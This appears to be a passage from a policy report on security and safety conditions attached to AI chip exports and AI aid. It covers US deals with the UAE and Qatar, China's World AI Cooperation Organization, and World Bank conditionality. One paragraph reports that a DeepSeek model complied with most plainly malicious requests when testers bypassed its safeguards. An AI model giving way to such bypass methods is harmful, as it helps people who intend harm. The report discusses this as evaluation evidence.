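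The order of the reasons would not prove much by itself, but officials were also more specific about the alliance, where they could point to a particular war and a particular sum of money. On export controls, they called the UAE a regional leader without giving a number of inspections, a list of broken smuggling rings or a test it had passed. A "commitment" to preventing diversion does not show that the country has prevented it. Many of the goods the upgrade covers, such as military equipment, satellites and oil production technology, have nothing to do with how well anyone guards AI chips.

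The timing also suggests that the alliance was a reason for the upgrade. Two weeks earlier, Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, praised the UAE's courage in an "incredibly trying time" (The National, 2026).

Some evidence supports the other view. According to Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister of state, called the decision a recognition of the country's export-control and compliance system. Israel fought the war alongside the United States and is still not in A:5, so alliance alone does not seem to be enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security will judge companies that apply for broader licence-free treatment partly on their "compliance capabilities and track record". It has also punished individual firms. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 29 entries to its trade blacklist that October, one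 of them in the UAE.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, saw a worse motive, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump cryptocurrency company. The same royal is behind MGX, an investment company whose chip applications the bureau has said it will review favourably. The Commerce Department did not immediately answer Freifeld's request for comment.

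Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* cautions that the published reasons are only the agency's own account. On that account, the alliance best explains why the upgrade came in July 2026 and was so broad, while decent export controls were probably a minimum requirement. Other governments will therefore learn little from the upgrade about what they would gain by guarding chips well. The alliance also makes a threat to downgrade the UAE less credible, because an administration that needs Emirati help against Iran would hesitate to carry it out over a smuggling case.

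### Qatar's 300,000 chips

In a deal with Qatar on 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The department announced "rigorous" requirements on physical access, remote access and customer checks, with continuous monitoring by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It linked the deal to an economic partnership from May 2025 worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes Qatari investment in the United States. It did not publish the security terms or any penalties for breaking them.

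The chips will arrive over about two years, so B, the benefit Qatar still stands to lose, will stay large until late 2028. By then the older chips will need replacing. It is too early to tell whether the deal has changed anyone's conduct.

Two thirds of the chips will go to American operators, which makes verification easier because the US government can subpoena, fine or prosecute an American company at home, whereas a Qatari one is mostly beyond its reach. The same preference for American ownership, which partly substitutes for inspection, explains the eight American firms on the UAE list and the pressure on G42 to become American. As a result, a buyer that wanted control over its own AI will have most of its advanced chips in foreign hands.

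### Penalties for countries that tolerate evasion

A week before the Qatar deal, the United States announced a much harsher policy for other chip buyers. The new rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Agencies rarely say that others wrote their rules, and the attribution suggests that the White House wanted to be stricter than the bureau had been.

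The rule closes a gap in the older controls, which stopped a Chinese company from importing advanced chips but did little to stop it from renting them abroad. An exporter now needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or less than 1 per cent of QAI's allocation. Data centres that work as one system count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's computing across several buildings.

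The control also covers data centres that take on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that shops and social media use to suggest products or posts.

The remote-access rule appears to apply to the Gulf too, because the bureau placed it in the part of the export regulations on forbidden users and uses, which the UAE's exemption does not override. G42 can receive chips without a licence, but it would need one to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company. The most important condition on the UAE is therefore now in public law, whatever the unpublished agreements contain.

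The second part of the rule now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau judges the risk of diversion there to be higher than normal. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. They could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export-control system, while the people and firms involved could face blacklisting or temporary export bans. Import restrictions would hurt exporters unconnected to AI, so the threat is much larger than the loss of some chips. The rule's summary sets no standard for what counts as tolerating evasion, so officials have wide discretion.

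Malaysia's case shows why that discretion matters. In July 2025, while Washington was considering restrictions on Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require permits for the export or transit of high-performance American AI chips. This was a real change of policy under pressure, but Malaysia was on the list sixteen months later. Singapore had also charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. American officials may have had good grounds to think that these efforts were failing, since a permit rule does little if nobody inspects the cargo. But a government in the region could easily conclude that cooperation brought no benefit.

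A small change to the earlier inequality captures the problem. Let q be the chance that a country loses its benefits even though it complies. It then keeps its word only if

(p − q) × B > C.

In the earlier case, where B is 100, C is 30 and p is 0.5, a q of 0.3 cuts the gain from complying from 50 to 20. That is less than C, so the country does better to cheat. Vague standards raise q. Harsher penalties do not solve this unless officials can also tell which countries are complying. In 2023 researchers found that the bureau had a single export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia. Unless it has added many since, it will struggle to do so.

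The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips but never came into use. The repeal removed a special export category for model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model. American rules now protect chips and computing time in much more detail than the models that run on them.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

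Alongside these bilateral deals, the State Department runs Pax Silica, a supply-chain coalition that covers minerals and energy as well as chips. The United States and six partners launched it on 12 December 2025 by signing the *Pax Silica Declaration*, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The UAE and Qatar joined in January 2026. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) records 25 signatories by August. The declaration is mostly a statement of shared beliefs, one of which is that trustworthy AI systems are essential to the members' security and prosperity.

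On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The signatories accept a common way of identifying what needs protection and promise to work together to protect it. This covers critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems, and sensitive technology, including know-how and manufacturing capacity, whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile state a military advantage or economic power over others.

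The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of their national policies and propose five working groups on pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in major industries, supply chains, secure hubs for trade, and the security and resilience of AI. The declaration says that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". These are security commitments in a loose sense, with no inspection, deadline or penalty attached. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The wider initiative aims at coordinated export controls, according to *U.S., nine partners sign deal to secure AI technology supply chains* (Alsaidi, 2026), and the working groups could eventually produce some. Neither category of protected assets covers harm that an AI system might do to its users, and none of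 the five groups has testing as its stated subject.

Signing did not reliably earn better access to chips. Qatar got its deal eight days later, but it had been negotiating with the United States since at least the previous year. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica, and on the day it signed the new declaration, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule requiring licences for chips going there.

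Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, calls the coalition's signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security. This criticism is likely to appeal to the many countries that lack the Gulf states' money and have not been invited to sign.

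## China's AI training, models and infrastructure for developing countries

China offers developing countries training courses, open-weight models, a weather-warning tool, and data centres and cloud services built by Chinese companies. It has also founded an international AI organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, and invites more countries to join. Chinese officials say that their help carries no political strings, which is largely true for safety and security commitments. The strings that exist are in loan terms, diplomacy, the models and, since October 2026, China's draft export controls.

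### From a UN resolution to the Shanghai pledges

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building. That September the foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented a Chinese action plan on the subject in New York and promised ten workshops and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. In June 2026 the World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led body based in Beijing, wrote that China had held "several" workshops, and more since the start of that year. China may well have reached ten, but this wording doesn't confirm it.

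The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) is broader, covering topics from electricity use to technical standards. It came out on 26 July 2025, the same day China proposed a new international organisation for AI. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the proposed organisation as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide.

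President Xi Jinping made more specific pledges at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that China will provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and give 30 countries access to its AI weather-warning tool. Caixin, a Chinese business publication, also reported plans for AI application centres with regional blocs such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

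If China divided the 5,000 places evenly among 130 countries, each would get about 38, or fewer than eight a year. Eight trained people could make a real difference to a ministry with no AI staff but could not run a national programme. The effect also depends heavily on whether a place means a two-week seminar or a master's degree, which the reported pledge does not specify.

China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, and other departments released an Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development at the same conference. LexisNexis' summary, *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026), lists the plan's eight initiatives, which include affordable access to computing power, open-source software, joint training and cooperation on AI safety. The summary mentions no budget, quantity of computing power or deadline. In *New Action Plan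 details China's Global South AI push* (2026), the consultancy Trivium China considers the plan the new organisation's to-do list, although the plan does not name the organisation.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), including China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Serbia, which is a candidate for EU membership. Eight more, including Viet Nam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

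On 6 November, China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organisation, as Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's government accepted it twelve days later, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) was still talking about getting the organisation started, so any training China had delivered by then came through other channels.

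The state news agency's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026) gives the fullest account of what members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization take on. Sun and Zhou report that the agreement covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership, and that joining does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or put unnecessary constraints on its development of AI. They do not mention any duty to test AI systems, report accidents, guard chips or exclude a supplier. The main activities are training, joint research and matching countries that need technology with those that supply it. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds the harmonisation of technical standards. Those standards could eventually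 bind members in practice if Chinese equipment followed them and other equipment did not.

Governments give up so little by signing up to WAICO that the number of signatures is weak evidence of its value. Members keep their other offers, so O drops out of the signing inequality, and C, the cost of the commitment, is close to zero. Any government that expects even a small benefit should therefore sign.

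### Safety and sovereignty in the texts

Chinese documents discuss AI risks, often in terms familiar to Western safety researchers. The 2025 action plan urges governments to assess risks, test systems and apply stricter rules to more dangerous uses. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO's purpose as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". A separate plan on AI ethics, covered in Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), calls for preventive measures matched to the level of risk.

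China has not tied a training place, a model or a data centre to a government's record on testing, so a recipient loses nothing if it ignores all this, and both p and B in the compliance inequality are zero. The ethics plan also asks countries to act in light of their national conditions, which leaves each government to decide how much caution is enough.

The emphasis on sovereignty goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023 and which China resubmitted to a UN commission as the Government of China's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025). Under the initiative, every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. Suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, and nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs or social system. These duties on suppliers might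 attract a small state worried about foreign manipulation of its elections, although the initiative provides no way to enforce them.

Read strictly, non-interference also rules out most safety conditions. A donor that provided a data centre only if a ministry tested its welfare algorithm would be telling a government how to treat its citizens. The principle also gives a Chinese supplier no reason to refuse a government that wants AI for surveillance or censorship.

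China has so far had less reason than the United States to ask for security commitments. Its companies publish the parameters of many of their best models, so recipients don't need to keep those parameters secret, and China's own chips are mostly less advanced than Nvidia's.

### The case for the Chinese offer

Chinese officials make their case mainly in terms of fairness. At the conference, Xi said that AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation" and objected to governments that "overstretch" national security and put their own security above everyone else's, evidently a reference to American chip controls. He also warned of a new "historical injustice" if poorer countries missed out on AI as they had on earlier technologies.

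*Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective*, a 2026 report by a team under Jiang at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes the argument in more detail. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil. In the team's account, rich countries first agree on rules among themselves, then present them as an international consensus and use their markets and alliances to press them on others. Meanwhile, American and European discussions of AI ethics rarely touch on training or technology transfer. From this point of view, a safety condition attached to aid is one more rule that the recipient had no part in writing. But Jiang and colleagues also warn that AI may contribute less to an economy where regulation is weak, and they want emerging economies to write more of the rules themselves.

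In Shanghai, Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office of WAICO, according to Caixin. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted practical results, such as wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries. Thailand's prime minister was most interested in using AI against online fraud and human trafficking. UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised China's open-source models but called for mutually recognised standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. Such standards would go well beyond anything China asks of recipients.

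China may also look like the steadier supplier. Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies makes this point in the institute's collection of expert views, *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). She mentions the short period in 2026 when foreigners needed American export licences to use Anthropic's models. A government that complied with every American request could still have lost access then. Chinese offers might therefore appeal even to countries that do not mind conditions but doubt that meeting them will protect their access.

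### What China has built and taught

Chinese institutions have delivered useful projects, but most of the well-documented ones predate the pledges. In June 2021 Macky Sall, then president of Senegal, opened a national data centre at Diamniadio, near Dakar. Huawei equipped the centre, and a Chinese loan helped pay for it. Sall ordered the government to move its data there from servers abroad, citing digital sovereignty. The centre gave Senegal basic computing capacity of the kind a country needs before its ministries can run AI, but it was built for ordinary government records and services and does not by itself give anyone the skills to train or adapt a model.

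In 2021, a university from Tianjin opened a Luban Workshop at a technical institute in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. Luban Workshops are training centres that China equips inside foreign colleges, and this one has courses on industrial robots, sensors and control systems. Students train on machines that stay in the country, and local teachers can keep running the courses. The workshop is probably worth more than sending the same number of people to a short seminar in China, though its courses are closer to factory automation than to the AI that Xi promised in 2026.

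In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister said that the country would deploy AI servers with Huawei's Ascend chips on a national scale, together with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Within about a day the minister's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei, and the trade ministry described the project as a private company's initiative. The US Commerce Department had warned companies about using Ascend chips a week earlier. The timing makes American pressure a likely reason for the withdrawal, although the Malaysian government did not publicly cite it.

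There is little evidence on the newer promises, and most of it comes from the Chinese government. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition of the planning agency's annual collection of cooperation projects contains ten. The collection is a selection of successes, so it doesn't show how many projects stalled. Blablová suspects that WAICO so far mostly groups together bilateral work already under way. The weather tool fits that description, because China had presented it at the same conference in 2025, a year before Xi promised it to 30 countries.

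### Strings outside the agreement

Purchase requirements are the easiest condition to find. China's Export-Import Bank, which makes the government's concessional loans, normally requires borrowers to use a Chinese contractor and make at least half of the project's purchases from China. These loans are therefore tied aid, and the threshold is close to the 51 per cent in the American programme's content test. A borrower that builds a data centre this way will usually end up with Chinese servers and would have to pay again to replace them. Training places and open-weight models do not have this requirement. Chinese loan contracts also contain other conditions, such as confidentiality clauses.

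How much Chinese models make a recipient dependent on China varies with the recipient's resources. Many of these models come with licences that let anyone run, change and sell them. A recipient can use them on American chips or rent them from a non-Chinese cloud company, and it can keep using a downloaded copy even if its relations with Beijing break down. But the largest models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released during the Shanghai conference, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 17 Nvidia H100 chips can hold in memory. Countries with little computing power will have to use smaller models or rent access, and if the cheapest host is Chinese, they will depend on China.

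The political expectations are less explicit. Zhou Enlai, then premier, promised in 1964 that China would attach no conditions to its aid, and Chinese leaders have repeated the promise ever since. Yet *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher, Fuchs et al., 2018) found that Chinese aid in Africa favoured governments that voted with China at the United Nations and did not recognise Taiwan. The study cannot fully separate the effect of votes on aid from the effect of aid on votes. The link with Taiwan is clearer. When China promised duty-free access to African exporters in 2025, it left out only Eswatini, the one African state with diplomatic ties to Taipei. Recognition of Beijing is in effect an ex ante condition, but nearly every developing country already meets it, so it rarely changes what a recipient does.

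Blablová expects WAICO to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. In the same CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, argues that officials who train in Chinese programmes and adopt Chinese standards may come to see state control of information as normal. This could happen without any formal condition on the aid, and a recipient might not notice it. Caster's worry is plausible, but it is a prediction, and he accepts that China's bid to lead AI governance is for now "more aspirational than impactful".

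Some limits are built into the models. Chinese rules from 2023 require public generative AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that could undermine the state. The rules do not apply to services offered only abroad, but companies usually train one model for both markets, and many Chinese models refuse or deflect questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen killings. Skilled users can undo this through retraining, as the American company Perplexity did with a version of DeepSeek's R1 model it published in February 2025, but the governments most likely to need outside help with AI are the least able to do so. A health ministry adapting a model for nurses may never encounter these refusals, but an education ministry using the same model in history lessons probably will.

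Weak safeguards may matter more than censorship for the rest of the world. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports, and companies have since replaced all the models tested. But Blablová also refers to studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to manipulate than Western ones, and suggests that WAICO could improve matters by encouraging members to test more rigorously. This safety measure would suit China's approach because suppliers would do the testing without requiring any commitments from recipients.

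### China's draft controls on AI exports

On 16 October 2026, three months after Xi criticised the overuse of national security, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft does not cover foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse. Exporters already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk reported in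 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

If China adopts the draft, recipients will find it easiest to get AI in the form that gives them the least control. A ministry could use a restricted Chinese model over the internet without a licence, but a company would need one to install the same model in the ministry's own data centre. Senegal built its data centre at Diamniadio to avoid depending on servers abroad.

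The open-source exemption protects a large part of the current offer, and China cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. Access to later versions is less certain. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that Chinese companies earn very little from models they give away and that this may leave them too weak to keep competing. Companies short of money might stop publishing their best models, and a licensing system would let the government block publication. Countries that build their services on free Chinese models risk losing access to newer versions if either happens.

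The controls could also give China a way to ask for commitments. Its 2020 Export Control Law already requires foreign users of controlled goods to promise not to change how they use the goods or pass them on without permission. A similar clause in an AI licence would be a security commitment much like the American ones, and officials could add limits on dangerous applications to prevent misuse. The ministry has proposed neither, but the draft weakens the claim that China offers its technology to everyone on equal terms.

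### What this means for donors that set conditions

An unconditional Chinese offer does not necessarily undercut another donor's conditional one, and it is less of a threat to donors that ask for safety than to those that ask for exclusivity. Suppose again that an American package is worth 100 to a country, the commitment attached to it reduces that value by 30, and a Chinese offer is worth 60. If the commitment is to test public AI systems, the country can accept both packages and, provided that they meet different needs, end up with 130 instead of 60. If the commitment is to exclude Chinese suppliers, the country has to choose between 70 and 60, and a slightly better Chinese offer would win.

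This advantage disappears when the two offers overlap. If Chinese models and servers already meet most of a ministry's needs, the American package might add only 25, and the ministry would no longer gain by accepting a commitment that costs 30. Donors can avoid this by offering things that China supplies less well, such as the most advanced chips.

Indonesia and Brazil have tried to deal with both China and the United States. Each signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026 while continuing to buy American technology. The American chip rule of November singled out five countries, including these two, but the Bureau of Industry and Security did not mention WAICO. Singapore, a member of Pax Silica, is also among the five, so countries were probably not listed for joining the Chinese organisation.

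## World Bank policy loans and the principle of country ownership

The American and Chinese AI offers are too recent to show whether conditions change what governments do. World Bank lending has a longer record. In 1980 the Bank, which had mostly financed projects such as roads and dams, began lending governments money for general use in return for changes in economic policy. It called this structural adjustment lending. Borrowers promised to lower tariffs, cut budget deficits, lift price controls or sell state companies. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, set similar conditions, and other donors often made their aid depend on the same reforms.

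### Money in instalments

The Bank usually paid in two or three instalments, called tranches. *Is It the Journey That Matters?* (Moll and Smets, 2018) describes how a government first completed a set of agreed reforms, after which the Bank's board approved the loan and paid the first tranche. To get the next tranche, the government had to complete another set of reforms. The unpaid tranche was the benefit a borrower still stood to lose, B in the earlier inequality.

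The Bank seldom made full use of this leverage. Its own 1992 review found that borrowers had met about half of the conditions, while the Bank had released nearly all of the money. The British economist Tony Killick, who argued in *Aid and the Political Economy of Policy Change* (1998) that conditions rarely produce reform, found that about three quarters of second tranches arrived late because borrowers had fallen behind on their promises. The usual penalty was therefore delay, which cost borrowers little. If the Bank holds back $50 million for nine months and the borrower pays 10 per cent interest a year to replace it, breaking the promise costs the borrower less than $4 million.

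### What separated success from failure

Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, looked for factors that predicted whether a programme would succeed. Of 272 loans that ended between 1980 and 1995, they had enough political data to analyse 220. They measured success by the ratings of the Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the board and not to the managers who made the loans. By that measure, 36 per cent of the programmes failed. The ratings seem meaningful, since inflation three years after a programme had improved by about 33 percentage points more in programmes rated successful than in those rated failures.

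In 75 per cent of cases, four political facts about the borrower correctly predicted whether a loan would be judged a success: whether voters had elected the government, how long it had held power, how often the country had government crises, and how ethnically divided it was. Other things being equal, a recently elected reformer had about a 95 per cent chance of success, against 65 per cent for an unelected leader who had held power for 13 years. But predicting success every time would have been right in 64 per cent of cases, so the political facts improved accuracy by only about 11 percentage points.

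The Bank's own actions seemed to matter much less. Successful programmes carried 45 conditions on average and failed ones 44, and the loans were of similar size. Failed programmes received about 50 per cent more staff time for supervision, but this was because the Bank sent more people to loans already in trouble. To correct for this, Dollar and Svensson used country characteristics, such as region and population, that influenced staff time but did not seem to influence reform. They then found no effect of preparation or supervision on success, and concluded that the role of donors is to "identify reformers not to create them".

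The study supports a narrower conclusion than its readers often draw. The corrected estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit from better preparation. More important, every programme in the data had a loan, so Dollar and Svensson could compare programmes with more or less supervision but not reform with and without a loan, as they acknowledge. The study is therefore good evidence that a donor cannot rescue a failing agreement by adding conditions and staff, but it does not measure how much additional reform the loans themselves produced.

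### Why the money did not buy reform

Collier (2001), in *Consensus Building, Knowledge, and Conditionality*, drew a stronger conclusion from the evidence, writing that aid had not, on average, speeded policy change. Collier, then director of the Bank's research group, thought that aid did create an incentive to reform but that other effects cancelled it out. Aid relieves the budget crisis that makes reform urgent. Governments that want a reform normally don't need to be paid for it, and the others have little reason to keep it once the money has arrived. The lender also wants its earlier loans repaid and fears that cutting a borrower off will cause a default. Other interests in the donor countries try to use the loans for their own ends, such as winning votes at the United Nations.

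Cash that fills a budget gap removes a reason to reform. This problem should be smaller with AI aid, because a grant of computing power gives a ministry more AI to test. But the problem that governments may not keep their promises after receiving aid applies in full.

The cases Collier cites suggest that aid conditions can help willing governments, so Collier's claim that such governments don't need the aid is too strong. In ten African countries that a Bank team studied, no aid package started a lasting reform. But once governments had begun reforming on their own, they found conditions useful, because committing to two or three vital changes showed their own officials what mattered. Dollar and Svensson similarly call a loan a way for reformers to tie their own hands. A minister who wants AI systems tested, but whose colleagues do not, might welcome a donor's condition for the same reason.

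The pressure on aid agencies to spend their budgets explains much of why lenders paid out despite broken promises. *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done* (Svensson, 2003) proposes a shared pot to change this. Suppose an agency sets aside 100 for each of two countries and one breaks its promise. Withholding that country's 100 leaves the agency with unspent money. If the agency instead sets aside 200 for the pair and divides it by performance, paying that country in full takes money from the one that kept its promise, and officials would have to answer to the country that lost out. However, it is hard to rank a country that promised to free grain prices against one that promised to privatise a bank, and a drought can make a diligent government's performance look poor.

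The individuals involved also face few consequences for a bad decision. Dollar and Svensson quote a former chief economist of the Swedish aid agency as saying that by the time anyone evaluates a project, most of the people responsible have moved to other posts. Taxpayers will not correct this because, as Svensson points out, they live in a different country from the people the aid is meant to help. An official who approves an AI grant today will probably have changed jobs before anyone knows whether the recipient tests its systems.

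### Kenya's maize reform

The story that Kenya sold the Bank the same agricultural reform four times in fifteen years goes back to a 1997 paper by Collier, who put the number at five in a 2001 essay. O'Brien and Ryan (1999), in *Aid and Reform in Africa*, examined each loan. Their case study is well informed but not detached, since Ryan was a senior Kenyan Treasury official for part of the period.

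The reform concerned maize, the country's staple food. The state-run National Cereals and Produce Board had a monopoly on buying it, and private traders needed permits to move it between districts. Four Bank loans included a promise to loosen these controls.

| Loan | Kenya's promise on maize | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1980, $55 million | Open up the cereals market | The reform did not happen |
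| 1982, $131 million | Review maize marketing and carry out the recommendations | The Bank held back $50 million for nine months, then paid; Kenya complied to the letter and later brought the controls back |
| 1986, $40 million | Restructure the cereals board | Kenya did not do it |
| 1991, $75 million | Let traders move growing loads without a permit | Kenya began, stopped, began again, and stopped by presidential decree in November 1992; the Bank cancelled the second tranche |

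The story is true in outline but not in its details. It gives the right number of loans, four, and they were made over eleven years. "Reversed after payment" describes 1982 well, but in 1986 there was no reform to reverse, and in 1992 the reversal cost Kenya the rest of the money. The loans also carried many other conditions, so the Bank was not paying for maize reform alone. The record is still damaging, because the Bank lent again three times on a promise that Kenya had not kept.

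The Bank's failure to enforce explains only part of this. The cereals board paid large farmers promptly to keep their political support, while small farmers could wait months. Seven official inquiries since the Second World War had recommended a smaller role for the state, and no government had followed their advice. Other donors were paying for new facilities and staff at the board, whose workforce tripled between 1980 and 1987.

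Elsewhere Kenya reformed a great deal, freeing all prices, opening foreign trade and lifting its currency controls, and it sometimes went further than donors had asked. O'Brien and Ryan conclude that in a severe crisis the promise of money got Kenya to agree quickly to ambitious programmes, but that domestic politics decided whether it carried them out. They add that in a few cases Kenyan officials made commitments they knew they would not meet. Reforms that a minister could make by decree went better than those that needed an institution to keep them going. This is a bad sign for AI safety conditions, since a government can ban a particular use of AI by decree but needs trained staff, year after year, to test every public system.

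### When threats became credible

The case against conditions rests mostly on evidence from the 1980s, when the Cold War gave Western donors a reason to overlook broken promises. The political scientist Thad Dunning argued in 2004 that a Western threat to cut a government's aid was hard to believe while that government could turn to the Soviet Union, and became believable when the Soviet Union collapsed. He reanalysed an earlier study that had found a small positive effect of aid on democracy in sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997, and showed that the effect came entirely from the years after the Cold War. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015), which covers 1973 to 2010, reaches a compatible result. On average, aid was linked to a lower chance of democratic change only during the Cold War, although dictators who were strategically important to donors could still use aid to resist change afterwards.

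Timing by itself is weak evidence, because many other things changed in Africa around 1990. Kenya shows both how powerful a credible threat can be and how hard its effect is to interpret. In late November 1991 donors froze more than $400 million of general support over stalled reforms and corruption. Two weeks later Kenya amended its constitution to allow opposition parties, though Kenyans had been demanding this too. Economic reform, which donors had also asked for, resumed only in 1993, during a financial crisis. About half the frozen money eventually reached Kenya.

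Donors may give more to governments that are already improving, so a simple comparison of aid and rights is weak evidence that aid improves rights. Carnegie and Marinov (2017), in *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion*, address this problem by using the presidency of the Council of the European Union, which rotates among member states. A country receives considerably more EU aid if its former coloniser holds the presidency while the EU is drawing up its budget. A West African government, for example, can't influence when France's turn comes, so the increase in aid is close to random, and the study uses it to isolate the effect of aid on the recipient's conduct. According to *Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation*, the data on the extra aid run from 1987 to 2006.

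The extra aid improved several measures of human rights and governance. This is evidence of additionality, which the World Bank studies lack. But the gains did not last long after the extra aid ended, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper that the economist Chris Blattman posted. The design also does not separate the effect of conditions from that of money, training or closer contact with Europe. It assumes that the presidency affects rights only through aid, which would be wrong if the former coloniser used its presidency to press for reform by other means.

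The World Bank also changed its method in 2004, when it replaced structural adjustment with development policy lending. It now usually pays after the government has acted, either in a single tranche or through a series of separate loans. Moll and Smets examined these loans and the last adjustment loans over 1998 to 2015, after reclassifying 21,509 policy actions from loan documents going back to 1980. Countries that took at least one relevant action under a loan had better economic policy, but further actions made no difference. Moll and Smets interpret this to mean that dialogue with the Bank matters more than the list of actions. Bank staff supply one of their two policy ratings, so they checked it against an outside index. It is still possible that governments already intent on reform are the ones that seek the loans.

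Donors of AI aid work in conditions closer to the Cold War than to the 1990s. China offers an alternative source of loans and technology, and the Gulf licences show that Washington also values some recipients as allies. Dunning's argument implies that a threat to withdraw AI aid will be most credible towards countries that neither power is courting.

### Country ownership

By the end of the 1990s many donors accepted that reforms last only if the recipient government wants them. They turned this into the principle of country ownership, under which recipients set their own development policies and donors support them. Ministers from rich and poor countries, including China, endorsed the principle in Paris in March 2005 and again in Accra in September 2008. The OECD's *The Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness and the Accra Agenda for Action* (2008) contains both agreements.

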